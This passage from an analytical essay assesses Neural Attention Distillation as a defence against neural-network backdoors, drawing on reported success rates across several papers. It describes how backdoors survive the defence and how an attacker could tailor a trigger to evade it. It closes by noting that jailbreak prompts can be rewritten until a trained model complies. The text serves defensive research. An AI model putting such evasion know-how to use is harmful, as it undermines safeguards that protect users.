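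It is less clear why this works, since the student ends up with a weaker backdoor than a fine-tuned network like its teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues argue that clean images barely activate the channels that detect the trigger, but that an attention map combines all channels and so gives even inactive ones a training signal. The formula doesn't support this. The derivative of the squared-sum map with respect to one channel is

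$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_k(u,v)}\sum_i A_i(u,v)^2=2A_k(u,v)$$

which is zero wherever the channel is inactive.

Matching attention maps lowered the BadNets success rate to 3.81%, while matching full activations left it at 98.44%. In ARREST, by contrast, full activations were the better target. One possible reason is that the teacher starts as a copy of the backdoored student, so their activations on clean images are already similar, and a strict penalty makes it harder for the student to change enough to lose the backdoor.

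### Backdoors that survive

In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that backdoor attacks still had a noticeable success rate after Neural Attention Distillation. They also matched the relations between different attention maps, which lowered the success rate by up to 94.85% compared with Neural Attention Distillation.

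Other evidence comes from papers that propose new backdoors and test them against existing defences. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) describes a backdoor in vision transformers that still succeeded more than 96% of the time with the defence applied. But the test used the map loss only at the input embedding layer and kept most of the network frozen, so the defence had little chance to work. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that answers questions about images. The defence lowered its success rate only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and accuracy on clean questions fell by 3.28 points. The test applied the defence only to the image part of the model because the language part doesn't have these maps, so the backdoor may have survived in the rest. The backdoor in *Invisibility Cloak* (2024) hides people from networks that detect body poses. The defence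 greatly weakened this backdoor but didn't remove it.

These results suggest that the method doesn't transfer easily to other architectures. They are weaker evidence about the small convolutional classifiers it was designed for.

### Why a fixed trigger is an easier test

Success against backdoors is also weak evidence that map matching stops adversarial examples, because the attacker acts at a different time. A backdoor attacker chooses one trigger $\delta^*$ before the defence begins. The defender then changes the network, and the attack works only if that same trigger still produces the target class. An attacker using adversarial examples acts after training and can search for a new $\delta$ for each image, using any within the budget that changes the prediction.

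A network can lose its backdoor and remain just as vulnerable to adversarial examples. A defence that made all but one in a million of the possible perturbations harmless would almost certainly disable a trigger chosen in advance, but every image could still have an adversarial example. Neural Attention Distillation trains only on clean images, and training that way gave Goldblum and colleagues' students of an ordinary teacher no robustness.

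A backdoor attacker can still plan for the defence. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested this by moving the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that it would shift the attention map less. With the strongest version of this trigger, the attack's success rate was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after their defence. They adapted only the trigger's position and brightness. A more determined attacker could simulate the whole defence while planting the backdoor and keep the trigger that works best against it.

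Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak tests included some wrappers that the models hadn't seen in training, which is harder than facing one fixed trigger. But the wrappers didn't change in response to the defence, so the tests were easier than facing a real attacker, who could keep rewriting a prompt until the trained model complied.
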